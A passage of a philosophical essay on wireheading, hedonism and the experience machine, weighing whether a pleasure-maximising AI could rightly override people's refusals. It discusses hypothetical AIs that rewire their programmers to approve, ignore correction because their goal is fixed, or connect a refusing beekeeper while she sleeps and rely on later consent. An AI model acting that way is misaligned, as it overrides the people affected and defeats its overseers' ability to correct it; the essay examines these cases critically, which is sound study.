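Muehlhauser and Helm blame their genie's behaviour partly on literalness. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows its owner's instructions exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. Literalness explains the trillions of meaningless reward signals, but not why a genie with hedonistic utilitarianism as its goal would fill the universe with tiny ecstatic minds. The theory itself recommends that outcome if such minds are possible and nothing else yields more pleasure, so a person who sincerely asked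 the genie to follow the theory has no grounds for saying it misunderstood her.

Telling an AI to satisfy human desires instead of maximising happiness would not necessarily help. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that such an AI might rewire us to want nothing except to lie on the ground. People's desires are inconsistent and often conflict with other people's, so replacing those desires would be easier than satisfying them.

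The longest-running argument about misunderstanding began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and making this recognition the basis of what more intelligent machines value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, objected that such an AI might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, and returned to the point in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard replied that tiny pictures would not fool a superintelligence, because it would be better than any human at recognising happiness, and that he had moved on from the idea.

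Yudkowsky answered that a system can distinguish a face from a picture and still give both a high score. If a million training photographs include no molecular smiley faces, the rule the machine learns might not exclude them. Even if it did, the AI would make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. This seems right, but it is an argument against using smiles as a measure, and it would not apply to a hedonist who had somehow managed to specify pleasure itself.

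Smart's account of the word "happy" suggests a subtler way an AI could misunderstand its instructions. He thought that calling someone happy partly describes her as contented and enjoying herself, and partly expresses approval of her being in that state. If he was right, makers who say "make people happy" are asking for pleasures they approve of. An AI that took this to mean only "produce the most pleasure" would miss the need for approval, even though everyone it wireheaded would be enjoying themselves greatly.

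### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects all such scenarios as incoherent. He criticises the psychologist Gary Marcus's remark that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip, and Muehlhauser's suggestion that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia. If a person seriously proposed this, Loosemore writes, most of us would question his sanity. He finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent, and odder still to think it could regard violent force as benevolence.

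In his main argument, Loosemore says a superintelligent AI would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip plan is the kind of conclusion a design error would produce. Loosemore argues that the scenario makes sense only if the AI answers that it does not care, and that it could answer this way only if its makers had built it to treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would contain a contradiction, and he expects that it would notice this and redesign itself.

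He also considers an AI with extra code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had called such code a good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The question is fair if the AI has a strict rule to ask first. But if programmer satisfaction is just another quantity to maximise, the AI has no reason to consult the programmers before rewiring them to approve.

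A direct reply to his main argument is that the AI does not need to think it is infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* describes Yudkowsky's view that the AI would listen to the protests, understand them, and know that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want. MIRI's technical agenda, quoted in Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a comparison with humans. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction understand the process that made them, but they do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent.

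I think this reply succeeds against most of Loosemore's argument, because being unsure about facts is different from being unsure about goals. An AI might rightly doubt that dopamine makes people happy, and one as careful as Loosemore describes would probably reject the dopamine drip for that reason and look for something that acted on liking instead. But it would still have no doubt that its goal was pleasure. It also wouldn't obviously want to redesign itself to take protests more seriously, since it would judge the new design by its present goal, and a version that gave way to protests would produce less pleasure.

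His charge of insanity is also weak against an AI that applies hedonistic utilitarianism correctly, because such an AI has not misunderstood anyone. If its makers are hedonistic utilitarians and it asks whether they really meant the jars, they should say yes.

### What language models add

In 2014 nobody had a general-purpose AI to test any of this on. Loosemore pointed out that there were no working examples of the rigidly logical machines his opponents had in mind, while there were about seven billion working human brains. He thought brains worked by balancing many weak constraints at once, so no single goal could override the rest. The neural networks behind today's language models are closer to his description of brains than to the logical machines.

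Barnett argues that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, is evidence against part of the older worry, because it generally did what people intended instead of what they literally said, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He contrasts this with a talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett thinks MIRI's researchers expected it to be difficult both to specify what people value and to get an AI to care about it. He thinks GPT-4 shows that specifying what people value is easier than they expected, but he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about it.

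Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that making an AI predict something is different from making the AI prefer it. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and did not have them itself. A third was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences, but doubted they still would once they became much more powerful and pursued goals for much longer.

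GPT-4 is several generations old, and it would be surprising if its successors were worse at working out what people mean. So it has become harder to believe that an AI told to "make people happy" would sincerely think its makers wanted electrodes. But a model that rejects the electrodes may have learned that people's refusals matter, or only that people dislike hearing about wires in the skull. In the second case, it might accept a painless spray with the same effect. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this kind of difference, between learning fundamental human values and learning surface-level preferences.

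An AI that understands its makers' intentions can still do harm if they want the wrong thing. If they were sincere hedonistic utilitarians, an AI that faithfully did what they intended would wirehead everyone, and would do so more competently than a genie that took their instructions literally.

### Which premises can one reject?

The objection that stimulation may not be the most efficient source of pleasure probably holds only for a while, because a very capable AI might improve on the electrodes people have tried so far.

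There are more lasting objections to the claim that more pleasure is always better. One is that only the pleasure of people who already exist counts. This removes the case for the 900 new brains and the trillions of tiny minds, but it does not help the beekeeper, who already exists and whose pleasure would rise from 5 to 50. Another is that pleasure is valuable only as part of something like a human life, with memories and plans. That might help her, since permanent bliss may not leave room for much of a life. But anyone who says this seems to concede that something about lives matters besides pleasure, and so to give up the first premise as well. Most critics reject that premise straight away and say that friendship or knowledge matters too, though philosophers dispute whether people's reluctance to be wireheaded is good evidence for this.

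The remaining claim is that a refusal has no weight of its own. Even a hedonist may have practical reasons to respect refusals, such as the fear an AI would cause if it ignored them. One can also reject the claim directly by denying that the right act is always the one with the best results. Smart himself notes that a philosopher like David Ross could agree that breaking a promise would have better total consequences than keeping it, and still call it unjust. An AI could likewise believe that only pleasure is good for the beekeeper and that the device would give her ten times as much, yet hold that it has no right to put her in it. It would offer her the device and leave her alone if she said no.

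## Does refusing artificial pleasure show that pleasure is not all that matters?

Most people would probably turn down the AI's device, and many would take this refusal as proof that hedonism is false. The argument is that people want real friends and real achievements as well as pleasure, so pleasure can't be the only thing that is good for them. Robert Nozick made the classic version of this argument in 1974, and for about 35 years most philosophers thought it was decisive. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher and one of the few remaining hedonists, describes its effect in the New Statesman (2025) by saying that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". Surveys since 2010 have made the argument look much weaker, but they haven't refuted it.

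### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks us to suppose that "superduper neuropsychologists" can stimulate our brains so that we think and feel we are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book while we float in a tank. We pick two years of experiences from a large library, live through them believing they are real, and then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Nozick also dismisses two reasons for refusing to plug in: nobody has to stay outside to look after other people, because they can plug in too, and a few moments of distress beforehand are trivial next to a lifetime of bliss.

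Nozick thinks we would still refuse, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the machine would confine us to a world that people made up. Nozick then imagines further machines to meet these objections, such as one that turns us into whoever we would like to be and one that produces in the world any result we would have produced. These don't satisfy him either. He is most disturbed that the machines would be living our lives for us.

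We can set out the argument against hedonism like this:

1. If nothing mattered to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we would plug in.
2. We would not plug in.
3. So something else matters to us.
4. If something matters to us for its own sake, then having it makes our lives go better.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for us, and hedonism is false.

The 1974 text clearly contains the first three steps. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reports that the philosopher Fred Feldman finds no claim about wellbeing in it, only one about what people care about. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick does ask whether plugging in would be the very best life. In that version, people plug in for life and friendly aliens run the machines. He doesn't object to shorter visits, which might teach us something or give acceptable pleasures "in limited doses". His argument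 therefore gives no reason to refuse a mild drug that lifts someone's mood for an evening.

The fourth step is the weakest. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) points out that "matters" can mean either that we care about something or that it is good for us, and that Nozick's argument shifts from the first meaning to the second. Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, but they all refuse a cure. They care about smoking more than anything, but it is hard to believe that it is good for them.

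The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore recommends a more modest fourth step, which says that many people care about reality for its own sake and that the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. This version is more plausible, but the argument now works only if there is no better explanation of why people refuse.

Bramble's reconstruction avoids the problem because it has no premise about what people want. In his version, plugging in would not be best for someone, but hedonism entails that it would be, so hedonism is false. He reads Nozick as asking what we would choose only to help us see that the first premise is true. But if someone doesn't see that, the argument gives them no further reason to believe it.

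### A pill for discovery and a rocket full of bliss

Two writers on AI have used versions of the argument to oppose building an AI that maximises happiness or pleasure. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that, in that case, he would make sure never to take them.

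Yudkowsky thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and also takes joy in it, so an AI that supplied the joy alone would leave out something important. He doesn't think discoveries or works of art have value apart from people, and he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody saw them. He also cares about whether people reach a good outcome by their own efforts, even if they would never notice the difference. He thinks this becomes an important ethical issue when an agent is powerful enough to improve people's futures without their knowledge.

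This clearly states what Yudkowsky values. Stock could accept all of it and still say that the pill would be better for Yudkowsky. Nozick's fourth step has the same gap.

Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* tries to improve on Nozick by adding neuroscience. He first asks people whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life, and then launch them into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could interfere. Most say no. This is closer to wireheading than Nozick's tank is, because the machine supplies only pleasure, while the tank also simulates experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend.

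Muehlhauser accepts that people can misjudge their own desires, so he turns next to evidence on wanting and liking. In one study he cites, rats that were short of salt for the first time showed brain signals of wanting very salty water, although they had never enjoyed it. He concludes that people want more than pleasure, and that we can't make an AI safe just by programming it to maximise pleasure.

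The second step is good evidence against psychological hedonism, the claim that people only ever want pleasure, but weak evidence against hedonism about wellbeing. One commenter on the post asked who argues that an AI should maximise pleasure because it is all that people desire. A hedonist can agree that people want many things besides pleasure and deny that those things are good for them in themselves. The neuroscience may even support her position, since an addict's craving for a drug he no longer enjoys is a real-life version of Silverstein's cigarette example.

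### What people choose in surveys

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested whether people would refuse the machine and whether changing the scenario changed their answers. He gave Nozick's original question to 79 people. He asked another 82 about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. This second group had to say what would be best for Boris himself for the rest of his life, ignoring his family and society.

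de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, had already turned the question round. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and in another they were millionaires in Monaco. The groups were small, with 24 students for each version according to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*.

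Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a new story about Boris, who would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more studies. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared an experience machine to a pill that makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change what they perceive. Inglis (2021), at a Chinese university, described a world in which every sentient being is on a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated life. She asked whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

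| Choice | Study | Chose or approved of the artificial pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 16% |
| Enter a machine, described more briefly | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Take a pill instead | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Stay in a machine, or leave it for prison | de Brigard | 87% |
| Stay in a machine, or leave it for a millionaire's life in Monaco | de Brigard | 50% |
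| For a stranger, a machine that is much more enjoyable than reality | Weijers | 54.5% |
| For a stranger, a machine that is exactly as enjoyable as reality | Rowland | Under 10% |
| A constant high for every sentient being | Inglis | 5.3% |

Nozick was right that most people would refuse his machine. But people's answers change so much with the details of the scenario that their refusals can't simply reflect a fixed, overriding preference for reality. The result for the pill is especially relevant to a benevolent AI, because many people who object to being put in a tank might accept a pill. They would not necessarily be inconsistent, since someone on the pill still sees the real world and talks to real people. She loses only the fit between her feelings and what is happening to her.

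All of these people were answering a hypothetical question. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks that what people say they would do is almost worthless evidence, and that if the machine existed and were easy to get, the streets would be deserted. He may be right, but the rats in Olds's experiments also found stimulation very hard to leave alone, which was not good evidence that they enjoyed it.

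### Are people just attached to the life they have?

Some hedonists attribute the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If they are right, people who are already in a machine should tend to stay there. Half of de Brigard's students chose to stay even when offered a life in Monaco, while only 16 per cent of Weijers's participants would enter a machine. The 87 per cent who preferred the machine to prison are much weaker evidence of this bias, because someone who cared a great deal about reality might still prefer the machine to a prison cell.

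De Brigard concludes that the refusals are not evidence that people value being in touch with reality. This goes too far. Rowland points out that de Brigard's scenarios make status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias. Half the students still chose to leave the machine, though some may have done so for the money.

The first story about Boris is a better test because he has spent equal time in the machine and in reality, and participants aren't choosing for themselves. The large majority for reality disappears in this version, so status quo bias probably explains a good part of the original result. But more than four in ten participants still thought reality would be best for him. If hedonism were true and people could see that it was, nearly everyone should have chosen the machine for him, because it was vastly more enjoyable, it always worked, and he would never know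 he was in it.

Those who chose the machine for Boris were not necessarily hedonists either. Some may think that reality is good for people but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and designed his own version of the story to detect it. When the machine and reality offered equal pleasure, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

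Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, object that comparisons of this kind offer reality as a "freebie". Suppose a participant is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true. She should still choose reality, because Boris loses no pleasure and she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that reality adds something to his life. Her answer would make her look like an opponent of hedonism, even though she is nearly certain that it is true. Rowland also gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which was a serious mistake according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

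Both criticisms are fair, so the figure of 90 per cent doesn't measure how much people value reality. The study is still useful because Rowland asked participants to explain their choices. Most of those who chose reality said that it matters in itself, which is not how someone would normally describe hedging a bet. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Together, Rowland's and Weijers's results suggest that most people place some value on reality and that many would trade it for enough pleasure.

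Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, also recommends comparing lives that feel identical from the inside, and concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out. This seems about right, though opponents of hedonism disagree about which comparison is best. Bramble finds it easier to believe that two lives with identical experiences are equally good than that someone halfway through life would do best to plug in.

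### Do people believe in the machine, and can they ignore everyone else?

Some people who refuse have not accepted the terms of the thought experiment. They worry that the machine will break down, or that it won't really be blissful. Weijers found this sort of resistance in 34 per cent of the refusals to Nozick's original question. Another 10 per cent showed signs that people had imagined something more sinister than Nozick described.

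About 66 of Weijers's 79 participants refused to plug in and about 13 accepted. If we exclude every refusal in either category, about 37 remain, still nearly three times the number who accepted. This probably excludes too many, because Weijers counted people who found the machine unnatural as having overactive imaginations, and its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Disbelief in the machine therefore explains some of the refusals but not most of them.

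In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019), Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the instructions better than laypeople by giving both groups several versions of the scenario. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople imagined the scenario wrongly in one of these ways. Some philosophers said they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad.

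Those are good reasons not to plug in, but they don't bear on whether the machine would be good for the person in it. Someone who thinks the machine would be wonderful for her, but that her children need her, should refuse. So a survey that asks only "would you enter?", as the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers did (a blog post by Carrier gives the wording), can't show whether people who refuse think the machine would be bad for them.

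Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, think that our moral views also distort how we compare lives that feel identical. The real novelist gives the world a novel and the one in the tank doesn't, so we judge the first life better and mistakenly conclude that it is better for the novelist. Rowland and Weijers both told participants to consider only what was best for Boris, but people can't always set their moral views aside when a questionnaire asks them to. This reply is hard to refute with the surveys we have. It applies especially to Inglis's result, since "is this a good future?" sounds like a question about how the world should be rather than how well anyone's life is going.

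Weijers (2018) planned further experiments to separate the value of reality from the value of relationships. This would help because someone who refuses the tank may just not want to leave her sister, and may have no strong feelings about reality in general.

### Does the attachment to reality itself serve pleasure?

Silverstein accepts that people care about reality for its own sake, and tries to explain this in a way that supports hedonism. When a desire leads us to happiness, it grows stronger. Someone who studies philosophy because she enjoys it may end up wanting to study it even on days when she doesn't enjoy it. Being deceived usually ends badly, so we learn to want the truth, and eventually want it for its own sake. People who pursue only their own happiness also tend not to find it, so we learn to aim at other things.

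On this account, people recoil from the machine because of habits that have helped make them happy in ordinary life. Those habits mislead them in this rare case because the machine completely separates happiness from reality. Silverstein then makes the bolder claim that, if all our desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing that is good for us.

Crisp, as Bramble summarises him, gives an evolutionary explanation of why we value honesty and accomplishment. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about real accomplishment became better hunters and got more food and esteem from the group. We may have inherited their values whether or not honesty and accomplishment are good for us in themselves.

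These explanations are plausible, but they are in tension with the first reply. De Brigard suggests that people may not value reality much and just want to keep the life they have, while Silverstein and Crisp explain why people do value reality. Both may be partly true, but a hedonist who relies heavily on one has less need for the other. The survey results don't show whether people have a learned attachment to reality or a correct belief that reality is good for us, since both would make people refuse.

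The rats that wanted salt before they had ever enjoyed it are a small problem for Silverstein, because they show that not every desire comes from past pleasure. He says his argument only needs happiness to be a major source of our desires. That may be enough to cast doubt on people's reluctance to plug in, but the bolder argument relied on all our desires pointing to happiness.

Lin's objection is more serious. Even if happiness had shaped all our desires, it would not follow that happiness is the only thing good for us. And if we have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, that doesn't make the judgement that reproduction is good more reliable than our other judgements. Bramble adds that we have to rely on some intuitions about wellbeing, and asks which ones remain credible once their origins are explained in this way. The belief that pleasure is good for us presumably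 has a similar origin, so if such an origin is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits that one too.

Nozick also has an argument that doesn't involve a machine. He compares two lives with the same total happiness, one that gets steadily better and one that gets steadily worse. Over four twenty-year periods, the first might score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second 8, 6, 4 and 2. Most of us would prefer the first, and would give up a little happiness to have it. This preference can't be explained by doubts about strange technology or reluctance to abandon one's family, since the comparison involves neither. A hedonist can still say that the preference is a mistake, but she needs a new explanation of why we make it.

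### Desire theory has trouble with the machine too

Desire theorists often use the experience machine against hedonism and assume it poses no problem for their own view. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so life in the machine would frustrate their desires however pleasant it felt. Lowe and Stenberg argued in 2017 that the machine is a problem for desire theories too, and Bramble raised the same worry in 2016.

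Suppose a man doesn't care whether anything is real. He wants the experience of climbing mountains and being loved, he understands exactly what the machine is, and he asks to go in. The machine would satisfy all of his desires, so desire theory implies, as hedonism does, that life inside it would be excellent for him. Bramble thinks most of us would still feel that the man was missing something, even if we thought he understood his own preferences. If having this feeling when we imagine ourselves in the machine is evidence against hedonism, then having it about this man should be evidence against desire theory too.

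Nozick says that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. On this view, the experience machine thought experiment supports something like an objective list theory of well-being.

A desire theorist could reply that this intuition is much less secure than the original one. Most of Weijers's participants recommended the machine for Boris without knowing whether he wanted it, so they can't have thought that everyone in a machine is missing something more important than pleasure. She can also question whether it is strange to say that the man knows what is good for him. Silverstein quotes a related challenge from D. W. Haslett, who asks why something that could never affect our experiences would make us worse off. An objective-list theorist has to answer this for a man who would never notice the loss and doesn't mind it in advance.

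The objection probably weakens desire theory less than the original argument weakens hedonism, but it does show that an AI guided by people's desires would not reliably keep them out of the tank.

### A refusal is more than evidence

Suppose better surveys showed that every refusal came from bias, disbelief or habit. The beekeeper's refusal would then be no evidence that the device would be bad for her. An AI that treated refusals only as evidence could ignore hers, much as a doctor with a good monitor can ignore a patient's guess about her blood pressure.

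But her refusal is a decision about what others may do to her as well as a guess about her wellbeing. If a patient turns down an operation because she hates hospitals, her refusal is no evidence about whether it would help, yet the surgeon still may not operate. Silverstein argues that our desires are fallible signs of what is good for us. Even if he is right, that would not permit anyone to put us in a machine.

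The AI might answer that a biased refusal isn't properly voluntary, so even a soft paternalist could override it. But status quo bias alone can't invalidate a refusal. If it invalidated the beekeeper's refusal to enter the machine, it would also invalidate the refusal of someone already inside to leave for Monaco, and the AI could move both of them against their will. Whether a person can be mistaken in refusing, and be glad afterwards that the AI ignored her, is a separate question.

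## May the AI act without consent if the person would be glad afterwards?

Suppose the beekeeper has refused, but the AI connects her while she is asleep. A month later it asks whether she minds, and she says it was the best thing anyone ever did for her and that she was silly to object. If the AI could have predicted this answer with near certainty, it might claim that it had only acted on her consent before she gave it.

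Retrospective endorsement is approval a person gives to an intervention after it has happened. Parents often rely on it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, traces the idea to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who in 1972 described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise.

### Consent after the fact

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea to adults. Paternalism seems to violate a person's right not to be interfered with, and Carter argues that it is justified only if it meets a complex condition based on the person's actual consent. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter accepts explicit consent given before or after the act, as well as a disposition afterwards to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

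This fits the case of the man on Mill's damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him in time, but once he learns about the damage, he almost certainly won't mind that someone grabbed him.

With the device, the AI would produce the person's approval as well as the pleasure. If approval counted wherever it came from, a mad scientist could justify doing anything to passers-by by brainwashing them into accepting it afterwards. Chwang, who defends later consent, agrees that such approval is worthless, because it bypasses the person's rational processes. He adds that brainwashing is no special problem for later consent, since consent would be just as worthless if a surgeon brainwashed you into giving it before an operation. The man on the bridge uses his own reason to decide whether he minds, so his approval can count.

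Chwang admits that he has no full account of which causes spoil consent and which don't. Parents also instil the values that later lead their children to approve of how they were brought up, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. In the beekeeper's case, the AI could at least switch off the current and wait for the after-effects to fade before asking her. It would have to ask whether she approved of what it did, not whether she wanted to go back.

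Her gratitude would not show that the AI was entitled to act, either. Van De Veer imagines a gang that knocks you out and so stops you boarding a plane, which later explodes. You are glad you missed the plane, but you can still think the gang wronged you. Chwang concludes that consent has little to do with gratitude. On his view, you consent to something when you don't mind it, in the sense that you give up any claim to compensation, and you can do that even for something you never wanted. The beekeeper could therefore love her new life and still hold that the AI owed her compensation for taking the old one. Chwang also distinguishes not minding from having no attitude at all, so someone too euphoric to consider the question has not consented.

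Critics also object that the person might die before consenting. Chwang replies that a bank lends money today because of a future repayment, even though the borrower might die before making it. If we judge acts by what the agent could reasonably expect, a justified expectation of consent is enough. But this makes the theory more permissive the better the AI is at forecasting. Suppose a million people refuse the device and the AI correctly predicts that 99.9 per cent of them won't mind afterwards. It could then reasonably expect later consent from each person, so it would connect them all, including the 1,000 who would mind.

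The hardest case for Chwang is a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, justifiably confident that they will change their minds. Surely this is rape whatever they think later. Chwang suggests that Don Juan might have done nothing wrong if the woman did not mind afterwards, which is very hard to believe. His better reply is that sex needs special rules because it is so intimate, and that a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at any other time. Running a current through someone's reward system seems at least as intimate, and if it is, Chwang's own exception protects the beekeeper.

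Her two answers also conflict, so the AI needs a reason to prefer the later one. Chwang reports the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's proposal to follow whichever decision was most voluntary, and perhaps to favour the earlier one in a tie. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by Arneson, describes how central this idea of a sufficiently voluntary choice was to Feinberg's opposition to paternalism. The beekeeper was awake, informed and under no pressure when she refused, so her approval under stimulation can hardly be more voluntary.

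Later consent is not always necessary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that rescuing the man on the bridge was justified even if he later condemns his rescuer, provided the rescuer did not know that he would object. His protest does rule out any further interference. So an intervention can be right without later approval if the person's decision was impaired, but later approval doesn't seem to be enough to justify overriding an unimpaired decision.

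### "I'll be glad I did it"

The beekeeper's approval might still be good evidence that the AI did what was best for her. People reason like this about their own choices. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) recalls choosing between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, so she concluded that she should. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could reason the same way. She ought to wait, even though she would love the child and be glad she had it.

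Harman thinks the young mother's gladness is perfectly reasonable, even if the mother can see that her life would have gone better had she waited. Her reason for being glad is her love for a particular child, and before she conceives there is no such child to love. So a preference can be reasonable afterwards without being reasonable beforehand.

This contradicts Harman's principle of Reflection for Desires, which is roughly that if you expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, and expect to be no worse at judging then, you should have that preference now. The equivalent principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always meant to be true and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as we change and come to love different people.

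Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a reason to believe a choice was right, but other facts can defeat that reason. It carries little weight if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last of these seems likely to apply to the beekeeper, who after a year of bliss may find her old life with the hives foreign.

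One of Harman's examples is close to wireheading. Someone considers taking a drug that would warp her perceptions, so that she made terrible choices and was happy with all of them. She would be glad she took it, but that is no reason to take it. A hedonist can accept this, because the drug leads to serious harm and a wireheading device might not. But the hedonist then needs an argument that the device is good for people that doesn't rely on their being glad afterwards.

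The beekeeper would probably also be glad if the AI left her alone. Ten years later, she might shudder at how close she came to being connected. The appeal to later gladness would then support both connecting her and leaving her alone, so it can't be sound in both cases. Harman uses the case of Mary to reject choosing whichever option would produce the stronger gladness. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. She would be passionately glad if she had the fifth and only mildly satisfied at having been prudent if she didn't, but she still shouldn't have it. An AI that compared strength of feeling would nearly always choose the device, since it could make people's approval as intense as it liked.

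Harman's cases do not rule out a stricter principle, though she has doubts about it. Under this principle, you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. The beekeeper does not meet this test, because she would not regret being left alone. A man who refuses treatment in a panic, and would later reproach the AI for listening to him, might meet it.

Harman applies her account to deaf adults who are glad that nobody gave them cochlear implants as babies. She finds their preference reasonable, but also claims that parents should choose the implant, which she admits is controversial. Even if one rejects that claim, her distinction between being reasonably glad of a choice and the choice being right is useful here. Someone who already lives on artificial pleasure may reasonably be glad of it, and we can respect that without concluding that anyone else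 should be connected.

### Would she agree if she knew what bliss was like?

An AI that could not rely on later approval might turn to hypothetical consent and ask what the beekeeper would choose today if she were better informed. She has never felt anything like the pleasure the device produces, so she may be turning down something she doesn't understand.

Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, rejects this way of thinking. He argues that because wanting and liking are separate, whether a person wants the device after trying it depends on its design. One version could leave her desperate for more, another could leave her indifferent to whether it continued, and a third could make her enjoy every minute while wanting it to stop. He then imagines "anti-wireheading", in which someone rewires a man so that he is in excruciating pain and compulsively tries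 to keep it going, or to get it back if it stops. Nobody would say that this man has discovered he was wrong about not wanting agony, since the rewiring changed his wishes.

The example is good, but Sotala's conclusion is too strong. One commenter points out that a man might refuse sushi, give in to a friend, and then eat it all the time. We would naturally say he was mistaken about not wanting it. Another commenter explains why the beekeeper is different. The man who refused sushi wrongly expected to dislike it, whereas someone who refuses wireheading usually expects to enjoy it immensely.

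The commenter Wei Dai, whose earlier remark had prompted the post, answers with an example about ice cream. You are choosing between two flavours without knowing how either tastes, and you pick the red one because you like red. An AI then tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew the taste, and you would surely switch. He also objects that someone can know the device would give "the best" feeling possible without knowing how good that feeling is. This seems true. A person who has never felt anything worse than a toothache may know that torture is worse, but not how much worse.

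Sotala replies that knowing facts about the device is different from knowing what it feels like. Facts can change a person's choice only by appealing to what she already cares about. If she wants the best ice cream she can get as long as it isn't blue, hearing how good a blue one tastes won't change her choice. It is harder to give her knowledge of what the device feels like, because remembering bliss is not itself blissful. Sotala thinks her preferences would stay the same if the AI added only the memory. If it added something vivid enough to motivate her, it would be hard to say whether it had informed her or changed her. Ordinary tasting also works partly by making us want more, so the line between informing and changing someone is blurred, but the problem gets worse as the pleasure gets stronger.

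The best-known proposal to base an AI's behaviour on hypothetical wishes is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not help him, because he guessed wrong about where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was his "volition". For humanity as a whole, he proposes that the AI should work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

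Several parts of the proposal count against reading it as permission to connect the beekeeper, who wants a good life and may have chosen the wrong box. Yudkowsky says that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He adds that different precautions apply to genies, so the rule does not automatically apply to an AI.

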